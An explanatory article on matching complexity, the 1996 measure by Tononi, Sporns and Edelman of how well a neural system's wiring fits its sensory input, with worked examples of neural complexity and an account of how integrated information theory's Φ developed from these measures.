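# Matching complexity (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1996) and its place in the history of integrated information theory

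## Neural complexity, the measure that matching complexity extends

Matching complexity (CM) is a statistical measure of how well the internal wiring of a neural system fits the structure of signals from its environment. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman published it in 1996, computing it from how correlations within a system change when sensory signals arrive. Tononi later proposed integrated information theory (IIT), an account of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it, so the measure is part of that theory's early history.

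Matching complexity builds on neural complexity (CN), which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). CN came out of a puzzle about how specialised areas of the cortex work together. Cortical areas differ in anatomy, physiology and function. In the visual system, some respond mainly to colour, others to motion or form. Yet someone who watches a red ball roll across the floor sees one ball and reaches for it in one movement, and neuroscientists knew of no master area where the separate results come together. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman called the specialisation "functional segregation" and the working together "functional integration", and they wanted a single number that would be high only when a system had both.

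### From entropy to CN

The ingredients come from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its state, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible states. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four independent fair coins have 4 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing the state of one set of units reduces the uncertainty about another:

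MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Integration extends the same subtraction to any number of units, taking the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

The information theorist Satosi Watanabe had proposed this quantity before 1994 under the name "total correlation", as Varley (2024) notes in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*. Varley explains it by supposing that someone has to identify the system's state by asking yes/no questions. I(X) is the average number of questions they save by knowing the joint statistics instead of treating each unit separately.

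Integration alone would not have served the purpose, because for binary units it is largest when every unit copies every other, and a system like that has no specialisation at all. CN therefore takes in parts of every size. For each subset size k, one takes every subset of k units, computes the MI between the subset and the rest of the system, and averages. Then one adds up the averages:

CN(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

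Here n is the number of units, Xₖ is a subset of k of them, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all such subsets. MI across a split is large only if both sides can take many states and the state of one side depends on the state of the other.

There is a second way to write CN, and it makes the link to segregation easier to see. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, start from this version:

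CN(X) = Σ [(k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩], for k = 1 to n − 1

If integration grew in proportion to size, a subset with k of the n units would have k/n of the total integration. The formula adds up how far actual subsets fall short of that. CN is high when small groups of units are nearly independent but the system as a whole is highly integrated.

The two formulas are nearly equivalent. The MI across a split equals I(X) minus the integration of each side. Summing the average MI over every k from 1 to n − 1 counts each split twice, once from each side, and half of that total equals the integration formula. For odd n, halving only removes the double counting, so the two formulas agree. For even n, the size k = n/2 has only one term in the sum, so halving removes half of that term, and the mutual-information formula is larger by half the average MI at k = n/2. The difference matters only when comparing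 values from papers that use different formulas.

Computing any of this from recordings is hard, because an entropy requires the probability of every joint state. The usual way out is to assume that the units' activity follows a joint Gaussian distribution. Then

H(X) = ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)|]

where |COV(X)| is the determinant of the covariance matrix (the natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and dividing by ln 2 turns it into bits). The constants cancel in the MI, which leaves half the logarithm of |COV(A)| |COV(B)| / |COV(X)|. So a table of pairwise covariances is enough. The price is that dependence which does not show up in pairs disappears. Take two independent fair bits and a third that is their exclusive-or (XOR: 1 if the two differ, 0 if they match). Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian formula gives a CN of zero. The true value is 1 bit.

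### Four units, worked by hand

A system of four binary units is small enough to work through in full with the mutual-information formula. It can be split into one unit and the other three in four ways, and into two pairs in three ways. Each unit below is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pair splits are listed in the order {1,2} against {3,4}, {1,3} against {2,4}, and {1,4} against {2,3}.

| System | Average MI, one unit against three | MI for the three pair splits | CN |
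|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| All copies of one unit | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Two separate pairs of copies (x3 = x1, x4 = x2) | 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 2.33 bits |
| One copy and one XOR (x3 = x1, x4 = x1 XOR x2) | 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2.67 bits |

In each of the last three systems, any three units fully determine the fourth, so splitting off a single unit does not distinguish the systems. They differ only when split into two halves of two units each. When every unit is a copy, the whole system has only 1 bit of entropy, so the halves can share no more than 1 bit. The two separate pairs have 2 bits of entropy in total. The halves share both bits in two of the splits, but share nothing in the split that leaves each pair whole. The XOR system also has 2 bits of entropy, but its halves share information in every split. Integration would rank these systems differently, with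 3 bits for the copies and 2 bits for each of the other two.

The ordering is roughly what Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted in 1994, with two oddities. The first is how high the separate pairs score. The pairs are independent of each other, and a person asked which system is more unified would surely pick the four copies. But CN is an average over cuts, so it can be high even though the cut between the pairs contributes zero. Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *A Probabilistic Study of Neural Complexity*, proved more generally that if one sums over all the sizes and divides by n + 1, the complexity of two independent systems taken together is exactly the sum of their complexities.

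It is also odd that four copies score as much as 2 bits, three quarters of the XOR system's score. *A measure for brain complexity* says that CN is low both when the components are completely independent and when they are completely dependent. Buzzi and Zambotti showed that CN is zero for independent units and only for them. For completely dependent units, it is low relative to the maximum for a system of that size. Under Buzzi and Zambotti's normalisation, CN stays below 1 bit for any number of binary copies, while the maximum grows in proportion to the number of units, n (for large n, their bounds put it between n/6 and n/2 bits). With only four units, the difference is still small.

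According to the same work, systems in which all the units are interchangeable score poorly once n is large, even though the formula treats every unit alike. In the highest-scoring systems, units have different roles, and a sizeable fraction of the possible joint states never occurs. The XOR system partly fits this description, since it uses 4 of its 16 states and swapping x1 with x2 would change it.

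### Which wiring gives high CN

CN was of interest to neuroscience because it could be related to anatomy. In computer simulations of cortical areas, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman found in 1994 that CN was high when the connections shared several features with real cortical wiring. The connections were dense, strong local links bound cells into groups, the links among groups were patchy, and many connections ran in both directions.

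Barnett and colleagues later reported an error in the 1994 derivation of the covariance matrix from the connections. The error doesn't affect the definition of CN, but results from the model network needed to be re-examined. They replaced the model with a continuous-time version and found that, when connections are weak, CN depends to a first approximation on the number of connections and the number of reciprocal connections. Triangles of three connected units matter next, and longer closed patterns should matter less and less. This is decent independent support for the 1994 finding on reciprocal connections.

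Working in reverse, from high CN to brain-like wiring, has worked less well. Sporns and Tononi started with random networks, rewired them slightly over many generations, and kept those with the highest CN. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the selected networks had modules, as brains do, but lacked the highly connected hub regions that link modules in real brains. It adds that nobody had demonstrated the underlying assumption that raising CN raises a network's capacity to segregate and integrate information.

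### Where the statistic breaks down

A system of n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 bipartitions (ways of dividing it into two parts), which is 7 for four units, about half a million for twenty, and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. In practice, nobody can go through them all to compute CN exactly for a network of even modest size. Averaging over a random sample of bipartitions partly solves this problem.

The mathematical limit is worse. Zamora-López and colleagues considered continuous variables that are almost synchronised, with every pair correlated at 1 − δ for some small δ. With the Gaussian formula, the MI between k units and the rest is then close to

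½ log[k(n − k) / (δn)]

and this grows without bound as δ shrinks. For four units split down the middle, it is about 3.3 bits when δ is 0.01 and about 6.6 bits when δ is 0.0001. Binary copies can share at most one bit, but continuous copies can share arbitrarily many, so the ceiling that held down the four copies in the table is gone. In a random network of 100 nodes, the same researchers found that CN simply rose with coupling strength, all the way to global synchrony. They regard this as contradicting the purpose of the measure, and it is hard to disagree, since a fully synchronised network has no segregation left to balance. Their own alternative is the spread of the pairwise correlations, which vanishes at both extremes.

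CN is still usually described as peaking between order and disorder. *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* describes neural complexity measures as peaking at a balance of integration and segregation, and notes their use as markers of conscious states. Whether CN peaks depends on what one varies. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman illustrated the peak in 1994 with a covariance matrix they had constructed by hand, in which covariance fades with distance between units. Barnett and colleagues found conditions for a similar peak in a ring of units with a fixed average number of connections, when they varied how quickly the chance of a connection falls off with distance. Both cases concern the pattern of the correlations, not their overall strength. For Gaussian units, increasing the overall strength can raise CN indefinitely.

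More recent work describes CN in terms of redundancy and synergy. Information is redundant when any one of several units supplies it alone, and synergistic when only the units together supply it. Varley split the integration of a three-unit system along these lines and worked out how much each piece adds to CN. Information that each of the three units carries on its own has a weight of −1, information that only the three together carry has a weight of +1, and most of the pieces in between have weights that rise in steps of a third. He concludes that synergy itself reflects a balance of integration and segregation, and is not just another kind of integration.

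CN alone cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy. Three copies of one fair bit are about as redundant as a system can be, and the three-unit XOR is a standard example of synergy, yet both have a CN of exactly 1 bit. Varley's weights are consistent with this, because his pieces describe what an observer gains by giving up the belief that the units are independent. An observer who holds that belief has to look at all three units to know the state of the system. An observer who gives it up can look at fewer, both with the three copies and with the XOR, and in each case this puts 1 bit in the piece with weight +1. "Synergy" in this sense is broader than in everyday use.

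All of these results concern a system without structured external input. In the 1994 model, uncorrelated random noise kept the units active, and CN depended on how the connections between them shaped that activity. Brains receive structured input, and development and experience adapt their connections to it. Two cortices with equally intricate wiring could have the same CN even if only one was wired to fit the regularities of its surroundings. To distinguish between them, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had to include signals from the environment in their analysis.

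## Matching complexity: definition, a worked case and the 1996 simulations

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced matching complexity (CM) in *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain* (1996). CM reflects the change in a system's neural complexity (CN) when it receives signals from outside. Tononi and Edelman described it similarly in their book *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), where they called it "complexity matching". Fehlinger (2000) quoted that passage on a mailing list.

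The simplest reading is a subtraction, CN with input minus CN without it. But structured input makes units correlate even when nothing connects them. The readings of two light sensors on the same wall rise together at dawn with no wire between them. A measure of how well wiring fits input should leave such correlations out, and one way to do that is to subtract a third quantity:

CM = CN(with input) − CN(isolated) − CN(input alone)

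For the first term, the internal connections are in place and the signals arrive. For the second, the connections stay but the signals stop, so only background noise keeps the units active. For the third, the units receive both the noise and the signals, but the connections among them are removed.

A positive CM means that wiring and input together produce more complexity than the sum of what each produces alone. A CM of zero means that the two contributions add up, and a negative CM means that the wiring works against the correlations in the input. The plain before-and-after difference is larger than this CM by the third term, so anyone comparing values needs to know which version was used.

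### Two coupled units

Two units are enough to see how the three terms interact. Each unit's activity is c times the activity of the other, plus noise r, plus an input s:

x₁ = c x₂ + r₁ + s₁

x₂ = c x₁ + r₂ + s₂

The noise and input terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The noise terms are independent, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. The coupling c has to lie between −1 and 1, or the activity would grow without limit.

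A pair of units can be split in only one way, so CN (by the mutual-information formula) is just the MI between them. For Gaussian units, that depends only on their correlation ρ:

MI = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Adding the two equations shows that coupling multiplies the sum x₁ + x₂ by 1/(1 − c). Subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference x₁ − x₂ by 1/(1 + c). Positive coupling therefore enlarges what the units have in common and shrinks what sets them apart. Without input, this gives them a correlation of p = 2c/(1 + c²). Without coupling, the input gives them a correlation of q = 0.8/2 = 0.4, since noise makes up half of each unit's variance. With both, the correlation is

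ρ = (p + q)/(1 + pq)

(the same rule by which velocities add in special relativity). It follows that

1 − ρ² = (1 − p²)(1 − q²)/(1 + pq)²

Taking −½ log₂ of the right-hand side gives the isolated term, the input-alone term, and one piece left over. That piece is CM:

CM = log₂(1 + pq)

| Coupling c | CN with input | CN isolated | CN input alone | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.000 | 0.115 | 0.126 | −0.24 bits |
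| 0 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.861 | 3.252 | 0.126 | 0.48 bits |

The third term is needed because, without it, the uncoupled pair would score 0.126 bits even though it has no connections that could fit anything.

With c = −0.2, each unit suppresses the other, which almost exactly cancels the correlation in the input. The negative score comes from the mismatch between the coupling and the input, not from the suppression. If the inputs had a correlation of −0.8, the scores for c = 0.2 and c = −0.2 would swap. Uncorrelated inputs of equal strength would give a CM of zero whatever the coupling, because there would be no correlation to match. So a CM of zero can mean that the wiring is unrelated to the structure of the input, or that the input has no structure.

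At c = 0.9 the two units are nearly copies of each other. CN is already large and grows without limit as c approaches 1, the problem with synchronised continuous variables that Zamora-López and colleagues pointed out. In CM the infinite part cancels, because it appears both with and without input. The remainder levels off just below log₂(1.4), or 0.49 bits. This is an improvement, but for this input CM still has no peak at an intermediate coupling and is highest when the pair is almost completely synchronised.

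### The simulated cortical area

The 1996 simulations compared patterns of intrinsic connectivity in a model of a cortical area. When the connections among its units were random, CM was low. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman then modified the connections to selectively amplify the internal correlations that sensory input happened to enhance, and CM was high.

A four-unit version shows where the difference comes from. Units 1 and 2 receive inputs with a correlation of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, and each pair's inputs are independent of the other's. The noise and input strengths are the same as before. There are two two-way connections to place, each of strength 0.2 or −0.2.

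| Wiring | CN with input | CN isolated | CN input alone | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connections | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 bits |
| 1–2 and 3–4, strength 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 bits |
| 1–3 and 2–4, strength 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.01 bits |
| 1–2 and 3–4, strength −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.56 bits |

In isolation, CN is the same for all three connected systems because each consists of two separate coupled pairs. They are a small-scale version of the two equally intricate cortices that CN could not distinguish. CM does distinguish them. It is 0.48 bits when the connections join units with correlated inputs, and almost zero when the same connections run across the two groups. In a large network with random wiring, many connections join units whose inputs are weakly correlated, as in the third row, which is presumably why CM was low in the simulated cortex.

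The simulation tests whether the measure behaves as intended, but it is weak evidence about brains. The modified connections amplified exactly what the input enhanced, and CM measures that sort of amplification, so a high value was almost guaranteed. Other evidence is needed to show whether real cortex has a high CM, or whether ordinary learning would raise it.

Edelman already had a theory of how learning might do it. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) proposed that development first produces many different local circuits. Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, without changing the anatomy much. He called this "differential amplification" to distinguish it from the differential reproduction of natural selection. On this account, signals select among existing circuits and do not carry coded messages from one neuron to the next. Edelman was arguing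 against the view that the brain is a computer following instructions contained in its input. He held that the world does not arrive already divided into labelled objects, and that no two brains have the same fine wiring.

Edelman himself stated that correlations between groups of neurons must reflect the patterns of signals in the real world, in space and in time, if they are to serve adaptive behaviour. CM measures how far a system meets this requirement. He also proposed that when a stimulus activates several groups at once, some of the connections between them tend to get stronger. In the four-unit system, starting from no connections, a rule like this would link 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, because those are the only pairs whose activity is correlated. This wiring has the highest CM in the table. It is a toy case, but it shows that a local rule can produce matching without anything in the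 system computing CM.

### What a single stimulus does

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman also applied CM to individual stimuli. The sensory sheets (arrays of units that sample the stimulus, as the retina does) share only limited MI with the rest of the brain. A positive CM indicates that this limited MI triggers a large increase in MI between many specialised subsets within the brain. Tononi and his colleagues took this to be how a complex brain deals with context and goes "beyond the information given".

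*A Universe of Consciousness*, as Fehlinger quotes it, gives the example of a Chinese character. The character may deliver the same information to the retina of someone who reads Chinese and of someone who reads only English, but it means something only to the Chinese reader. Tononi and Edelman attribute the difference to what the stimulus triggers among connections shaped by earlier experience. They had made the same point in a short commentary, *Information* (1997), which described a stimulus as modulating the information that passes within the brain. They rejected the view that information passes from the stimulus into the brain and that context modulates it on the way. Stimuli still serve as triggers in IIT. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) assesses matching by the richness and diversity of the structures that stimuli trigger in a system.

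In the book, Tononi and Edelman also explain why they measure MI within the system. A television screen showing static goes through a huge number of patterns, which a viewer could in principle tell apart, but the patterns make no difference to the television. The brain has no observer inside it watching its activity, so they divided it in two, treated each part as the observer of the other, and measured the MI between them.

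"Large increase" needs some care, though. Suppose that the input simply adds to the activity of the units, as in the examples above, and call the two sides of a split A and B and the input S. Then

MI(A; B) ≤ MI(A; S) + MI(A; B given S)

With the input held fixed, only noise varies, so the last term equals the MI in the isolated system. The MI across any one split can therefore rise by no more than the information the input conveys to A and, by symmetry, no more than it conveys to B. In a linear system, the increase in CN that the input triggers can exceed the incoming information only because CN adds up the MI across many splits.

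Adding up the terms for different subset sizes can have a very large effect. If 100 unconnected units, each with noise of variance 1, all receive the same weak signal of variance 0.1, the signal conveys about 1.7 bits to the whole set. But CN rises from zero to about 32 bits, because its formula has a term for each of 50 subset sizes and the shared signal contributes to every one. With the third term in the formula for CM, CM is zero, as it should be for units without connections. With the plain difference, the small signal would look as if it had very large internal consequences.

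Brains are nonlinear, and the limit no longer holds when a stimulus changes how strongly areas interact. Such a change seems closer to what happens when someone recognises a written word. The interesting version of the claim therefore depends on nonlinear dynamics and cannot be tested with covariances from a linear model.

### Networks that evolved to track a target

*Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks* (Seth and Edelman, 2004) bears on whether richer surroundings go with more complex neural activity, though it uses CN rather than CM. Seth and Edelman used evolutionary algorithms to produce neural networks that controlled a simulated head and eye, with the task of fixing the gaze on a target. Some networks evolved in simple conditions and others in rich ones, which differed in both the environment and the build of the head and eye. Networks from the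 rich conditions behaved more flexibly and robustly, and they had higher CN.

The networks had to support target fixation, so high CN arose as a by-product of improving at a task. This makes the result more informative than those from experiments in which Sporns and Tononi selected networks for high CN. The result also connects CN to behaviour, which the 1996 simulations of CM did not do.

Seth and Edelman's result supports matching only indirectly. They found that the size of CN depended on properties of both the environment and the head and eye. A rich environment can raise CN by favouring wiring that fits it, or by sending in signals with more structure, which would raise CN in any network. The two effects cannot be distinguished from the value of CN alone, and CM was designed to separate them. Separating them here would require comparing the evolved networks with the same networks, first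 with the input removed and then with the internal connections removed.

### Measuring CM, and what a high value means

Those comparisons are easy to run in a simulation but very hard to run in an animal. Nobody can remove the connections among a cortical area's neurons while leaving the area's sensory input and everything else about the neurons intact. The third term would have to come from a model fitted to the recordings, and CM would be only as accurate as that model. The isolated condition is also doubtful, because an animal in a dark, silent room still receives signals from its own body, and the recorded area still receives signals from other areas.

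Arousal is a further complication. According to passages of the book that Fehlinger summarises, the complexity of a normal cortex's activity varies with the animal's arousal, and firing patterns change dramatically between waking and slow-wave sleep. A loud noise that wakes a sleeping animal could therefore change CN a great deal, even if the animal's wiring fits the noise badly. The animal has to be in the same state of arousal in both conditions, but many stimuli change that state.

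This assumes that the statistics are stationary, meaning that the probabilities of the states stay the same throughout the recording. Otherwise, entropies and covariances estimated over a stretch of time have no clear meaning. Suppose that two unconnected units have independent noise of variance 1, and that halfway through the recording the average activity of both jumps from −1 to 1. Pooling the two halves gives a correlation of 0.5, which is 0.21 bits of MI by the Gaussian formula. If the jump happens only in the recording with input, it adds 0.21 bits to CM, the same as the CM of the well-matched pair with c = 0.2. Learning also breaks the assumption, which is a problem for a measure of how experience shapes connections. The workaround is to measure CM before and after learning, over periods short enough that the connections hardly change, but short recordings give poor estimates.

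Even a perfectly measured CM does not show whether the fit is useful, because the formula has no term for what the animal needs or does next. CM counts every regularity in the input alike, so a system whose wiring amplifies the flicker of a faulty lamp can score as well as one whose wiring amplifies the movements of a predator.

A poor fit may sometimes be the better design. In the two-unit example, the inputs convey 0.87 bits to the pair at every permitted value of c, because the coupling only mixes the two signals reversibly. The pair with c = −0.2 therefore has as much information about its input as the pair with c = 0.2, and it carries that information in two nearly independent units. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory systems work to remove redundancy, and by his standard the pair with the negative CM is better. Amplifying a shared signal also has advantages, for instance when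 later stages are noisy. Whether a brain should amplify shared signals or remove redundancy depends on the task, but CM is positive for the first and negative for the second whatever the task is.

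## From neural complexity to integrated information: what the definitions show

Two years after the paper on matching, Tononi and Edelman (1998) brought CN into the study of consciousness in *Consciousness and complexity*, where they proposed the dynamic core hypothesis. They began with the introspective observation that every experience is a single scene and differs from a vast number of others the same person could have had. They reasoned that the neural process behind experience must also be integrated and differentiated.

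In a 2021 review also called *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues summarize the hypothesis as two conditions. First, a group of neurons contributes to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. A functional cluster is a set of neurons that depend more on each other's activity than on anything outside the set. Second, the cluster must be capable of many different activity patterns, which a high CN indicates.

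The cluster index measures functional clustering by dividing the integration within a subset by the MI between that subset and the rest of the system. In the four-unit system made of two separate pairs of copies (x3 = x1, x4 = x2), the pair {1,3} has 1 bit of integration and no MI with the other pair, so its index is infinite. Tononi and Edelman would have found two clusters here, each with a CN of 1 bit, whereas the CN of the whole system is 2.33 bits. In 1994, CN was meant to measure both integration and differentiation, but with the cluster index there was what Mayner (2023), in *Integrated Information Theory*, describes as a division of labour, in which functional clustering measured integration and CN measured differentiation.

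### The 2003 procedure

Tononi and Sporns replaced the pair of measures with a single quantity, Φ, in *Measuring information integration* (2003). Tononi then built IIT on Φ in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), proposing that the amount of consciousness in a system is its capacity to integrate information, and that Φ measures this capacity.

To compute Φ for a set of units S, one divides S into two parts, A and B, and replaces the outputs of A with independent noise, so that every possible pattern of output is equally likely. Then one measures how much the resulting states of B depend on A:

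EI(A→B) = MI(Aᴴᵐᵃˣ; B)

EI stands for effective information, and the superscript marks that A has maximum entropy. Since nothing in B can influence the noise, whatever A and B now share comes from effects of A on B. Some of these effects may travel through units outside S. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results:

EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

One then computes EI for every bipartition of S and looks for the weakest link. Raw EI values are biased towards lopsided bipartitions, because a small part can exchange only a little information however well connected it is. If raw values were used, Φ could never exceed 2 bits in any network of binary units, since the EI between a single unit and the rest is at most 2 bits, 1 in each direction. One therefore divides each EI by the maximum entropy of the smaller part, a correction that *Measuring Integrated Information*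 (2018) also explains as a guard against this bias. The bipartition with the lowest ratio is the minimum information bipartition, and Φ(S) is the undivided EI across it.

The last step is to find the complexes by computing Φ for every subset of the system and discarding any subset that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are the complexes, which in IIT are the candidates for having experience. Tononi and Sporns carried out the full search for a system of eight elements, which involves 3,025 bipartitions across 247 subsets, compared with 127 for the CN of the same system.

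The two separate pairs show how the procedure works. Correlations alone are no longer enough, because EI depends on what causes what. We therefore assume that the two units in each pair copy each other.

| Cut | MI | EI, both directions | EI ÷ maximum entropy of smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit against three (four such cuts) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 |
| {1,2} against {3,4} | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 |
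| {1,4} against {2,3} | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 |
| {1,3} against {2,4} | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

CN is 2.33 bits because it averages over the cuts. Φ depends only on the bottom row, so the Φ of the whole is zero. Each pair alone has a Φ of 2 bits and is a complex. *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* (Tononi, 2005) illustrates complexes with the same wiring under different labels.

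The new method keeps much of the 1994 one. It still uses entropies and mutual information across bipartitions, and Tononi and Sporns still modelled networks as stationary Gaussian processes so they could calculate the values directly. Tononi even gives "*MIB*complexity", short for minimum information bipartition complexity, as another name for Φ.

### From correlation to intervention

Suppose that all four units in a system copy an outside unit that flips at random, and that none of the four affects any other. Their CN is 2 bits, as it is for any four copies of a fair bit, but the EI across every cut is zero. Sarasso and colleagues say the practical reason for changing from mutual to effective information is that common drivers and correlated inputs can make separate things look integrated.

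CM had already dealt with the same problem through its third term, which brings CM for the four copies of an outside signal to 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 bits. Computing that term means removing the connections, which is also an intervention on the system, so in this respect CM is closer to Φ than CN is. The two interventions differ, however, because CM removes connections while EI leaves them in place and drives them with noise. The resemblance also does not show that Tononi and Sporns got the idea from CM.

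The other reason for intervening is that a recording contains only the states that a system happened to visit, while EI covers every state that one part could cause in the other. Tononi's 2004 paper illustrates the difference with two thought experiments. In one, no neuron in a brain is active, but all of them are ready to respond in different ways to different perturbations. Tononi's theory implies that this brain is conscious. In the other, electrodes make every neuron in a brain fire exactly as the neurons in yours do, while all the synapses are blocked. The theory implies that this brain is unconscious. CN would give the opposite ranking, because it would be zero for the silent brain, which has no entropy, and the same for the stimulated brain as for yours.

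Someone who doubts that a silent brain could be conscious has a reason to prefer CN here. There is also a practical problem, because nobody can drive half a brain with every possible pattern, and many of those patterns would never occur in life. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011), Barrett and Seth proposed measures that again use the observed distribution of states.

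### From the average to the weakest cut

Tononi's argument for using the weakest cut starts with a digital camera. A sensor chip with a million binary photodiodes has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states, more than enough to give every frame of every film its own state. But the photodiodes do not interact, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change how the camera performs. Tononi concludes that the chip is a million separate things with two states each, rather than a single thing with the full range of states.

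Unlike entropy, CN handles the camera correctly, because independent units have a CN of zero. CN goes wrong when the parts are themselves integrated. Tononi simulated a network of three modules, each with eight strongly connected elements, and found three separate complexes with a Φ of 20 bits each. Buzzi and Zambotti's result on independent systems implies that adding more such modules would raise the CN of the whole network indefinitely. The added modules would not increase the Φ of any existing complex, however. Tononi uses the modular network as a model of the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes very little to experience.

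Taking the weakest cut therefore serves the same purpose as the cluster index did in 1998, and it also helps determine which units belong to the system. Researchers choose which units to include when they calculate CN, whereas the search for complexes is supposed to identify the set.

This change does not depend on the change to intervention. Tononi notes that complexes can also be defined with ordinary mutual information, if the system is isolated and its own noise keeps it active. Such a measure would differ from CN mainly in taking a minimum instead of an average, and it too would give zero for the two pairs.

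High Φ and high CN still require similar wiring. When Tononi started from random connection weights and optimised for Φ, the best networks reached 74 bits. Their elements had different patterns of connections, and every element could reach every other. Making the connections uniform or rearranging them into small modules lowered Φ considerably.

### From many states to one

The 2003 version of EI is an average over all the states that the noise can produce. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) introduced a version, φ, for a system in one particular state at one time. It measures how much information the system generates by entering that state, beyond what its parts generate independently.

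An AND gate, which is on only if both of its inputs were on, shows how an average can hide differences between states. If the four input patterns are equally likely, the gate being on gives 2 bits of information about the inputs, because only one pattern could have caused it. The gate being off gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because three patterns remain possible. The average is about 0.81 bits, which is not the value for either state.

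Balduzzi and Tononi's reason is that a particular experience is informative because it rules out all the others when it occurs. In 2004, Tononi held that consciousness is a property of a system and that the system's current state determines only which experience it has. Since 2008, the state has also affected the amount of consciousness. The difference may be small for large systems. Mayner cites a proof by Marshall and colleagues that states whose integrated information differs from the average become less likely as a system grows.

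The change also removed differentiation from the formula. CN can never exceed a limit set by the system's entropy, so a system with few states must have a low CN. For a measure of a single state, the connection to differentiation has to be proved. Marshall and colleagues proved it using two measures of differentiation: the number of states the system can move into and the summed variance of its elements. Together these put an upper limit on average integrated information, so a system needs high differentiation to have high integrated information on average. But a system can have high differentiation without high integrated information, as in the case of the camera.

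The current version of the theory, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), looks very different on the page. It starts from the effect state that the system, in its current state, specifies most strongly. If p is the probability of that effect state, and p′ its probability after a cut, the integrated effect information is

φₑ = p log₂(p / p′)

or zero if the cut does not lower the probability. A similar expression covers causes, and the smaller of the two counts. For a unit that copies another, cutting the connection lowers p from 1 to ½, and φₑ is 1 bit. The cut between the two separate pairs leaves every probability as it was, so the logarithm is zero and so is the integrated information of the whole, just as in 2003.

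The theory has also changed how it scores some other systems. Tononi's 2004 paper gives a Φ of 10 bits to a chain of four elements, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, although nothing returns to element 1. The 2004 formula added the effects in the two directions, so a large effect in one direction could make up for the lack of any effect in the other. *System Integrated Information* (2023) describes the stricter rule of IIT 4.0, which allows cutting just the inputs or just the outputs of each part and requires the rest of the system to both affect every part and be affected by it. The chain now scores zero because element 1 has no inputs from the others to cut. CN cannot distinguish one-way from two-way influence because mutual information is the same in both directions.

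*Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) keeps the IIT 4.0 definition of integrated information up to its last steps, then brings differentiation back into the formula by adding a term for it.

### Where the environment went

None of these definitions has a term for sensory input. The dynamic core hypothesis already used CN rather than CM, and it predicted that complexity stays high in REM sleep, when people dream with hardly any sensory input. Tononi introduced Φ in 2004 by imagining a system disconnected from external inputs, as the brain nearly is when dreaming. Later versions treat the elements outside a candidate system as fixed background conditions.

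In the 2004 simulations, adding or removing incoming sensory pathways left the main complex (the one with the highest Φ) with the same members and nearly the same Φ. Each pathway interacts with the complex only through its point of entry, so a cut between them severs little interaction, and the pathway stays outside the complex. Tononi connects this result with people whose retinas stop working in adulthood but who still have vivid visual dreams.

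Φ describes only the isolated system, which is one of the three conditions that CM compares. It therefore cannot distinguish the two four-unit systems that CM did, one with connections that fitted its input and the other with connections that ran across the two groups. Both systems consist of two separate pairs with the same internal wiring, so Φ is zero for each system as a whole and has the same value for every pair.

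The founding paper of IIT nevertheless cites the 1996 paper. When Tononi introduces the measure, he cites his own work from 2001 and the 2003 paper with Sporns. He cites the 1996 paper where he says that the environment shapes the relationships within the main complex, a role he calls "an indirect and historical one" that works through evolution, development and learning. He cites it again for the claim that a system's ability to integrate information grows as the system takes in statistical regularities from its surroundings.

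That second claim does not follow from either definition. If those four units start without connections and learning links the ones with correlated inputs, CM rises. Each pair becomes a complex and has some integrated information, where before there was none. But the Φ of the whole stays at zero however long the learning lasts, because inputs to different pairs are uncorrelated. Whether learning produces one large complex or many small ones depends on the regularities in the environment and on the learning rule. Tononi and his colleagues returned to the question after 2012 with a new measure of matching, which they kept separate from Φ.

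### How researchers tell the history

Mayner, who wrote his dissertation in Tononi's laboratory, traces IIT from CN in 1994 through functional clustering and the dynamic core in 1998 to Φ in 2003 and the full theory in 2004. Sarasso and colleagues begin with the dynamic core and likewise go from CN to Φ. Neither account includes CM as a stage. The formulas support these accounts, although both were written after IIT had attracted followers, and such histories tend to leave out side branches.

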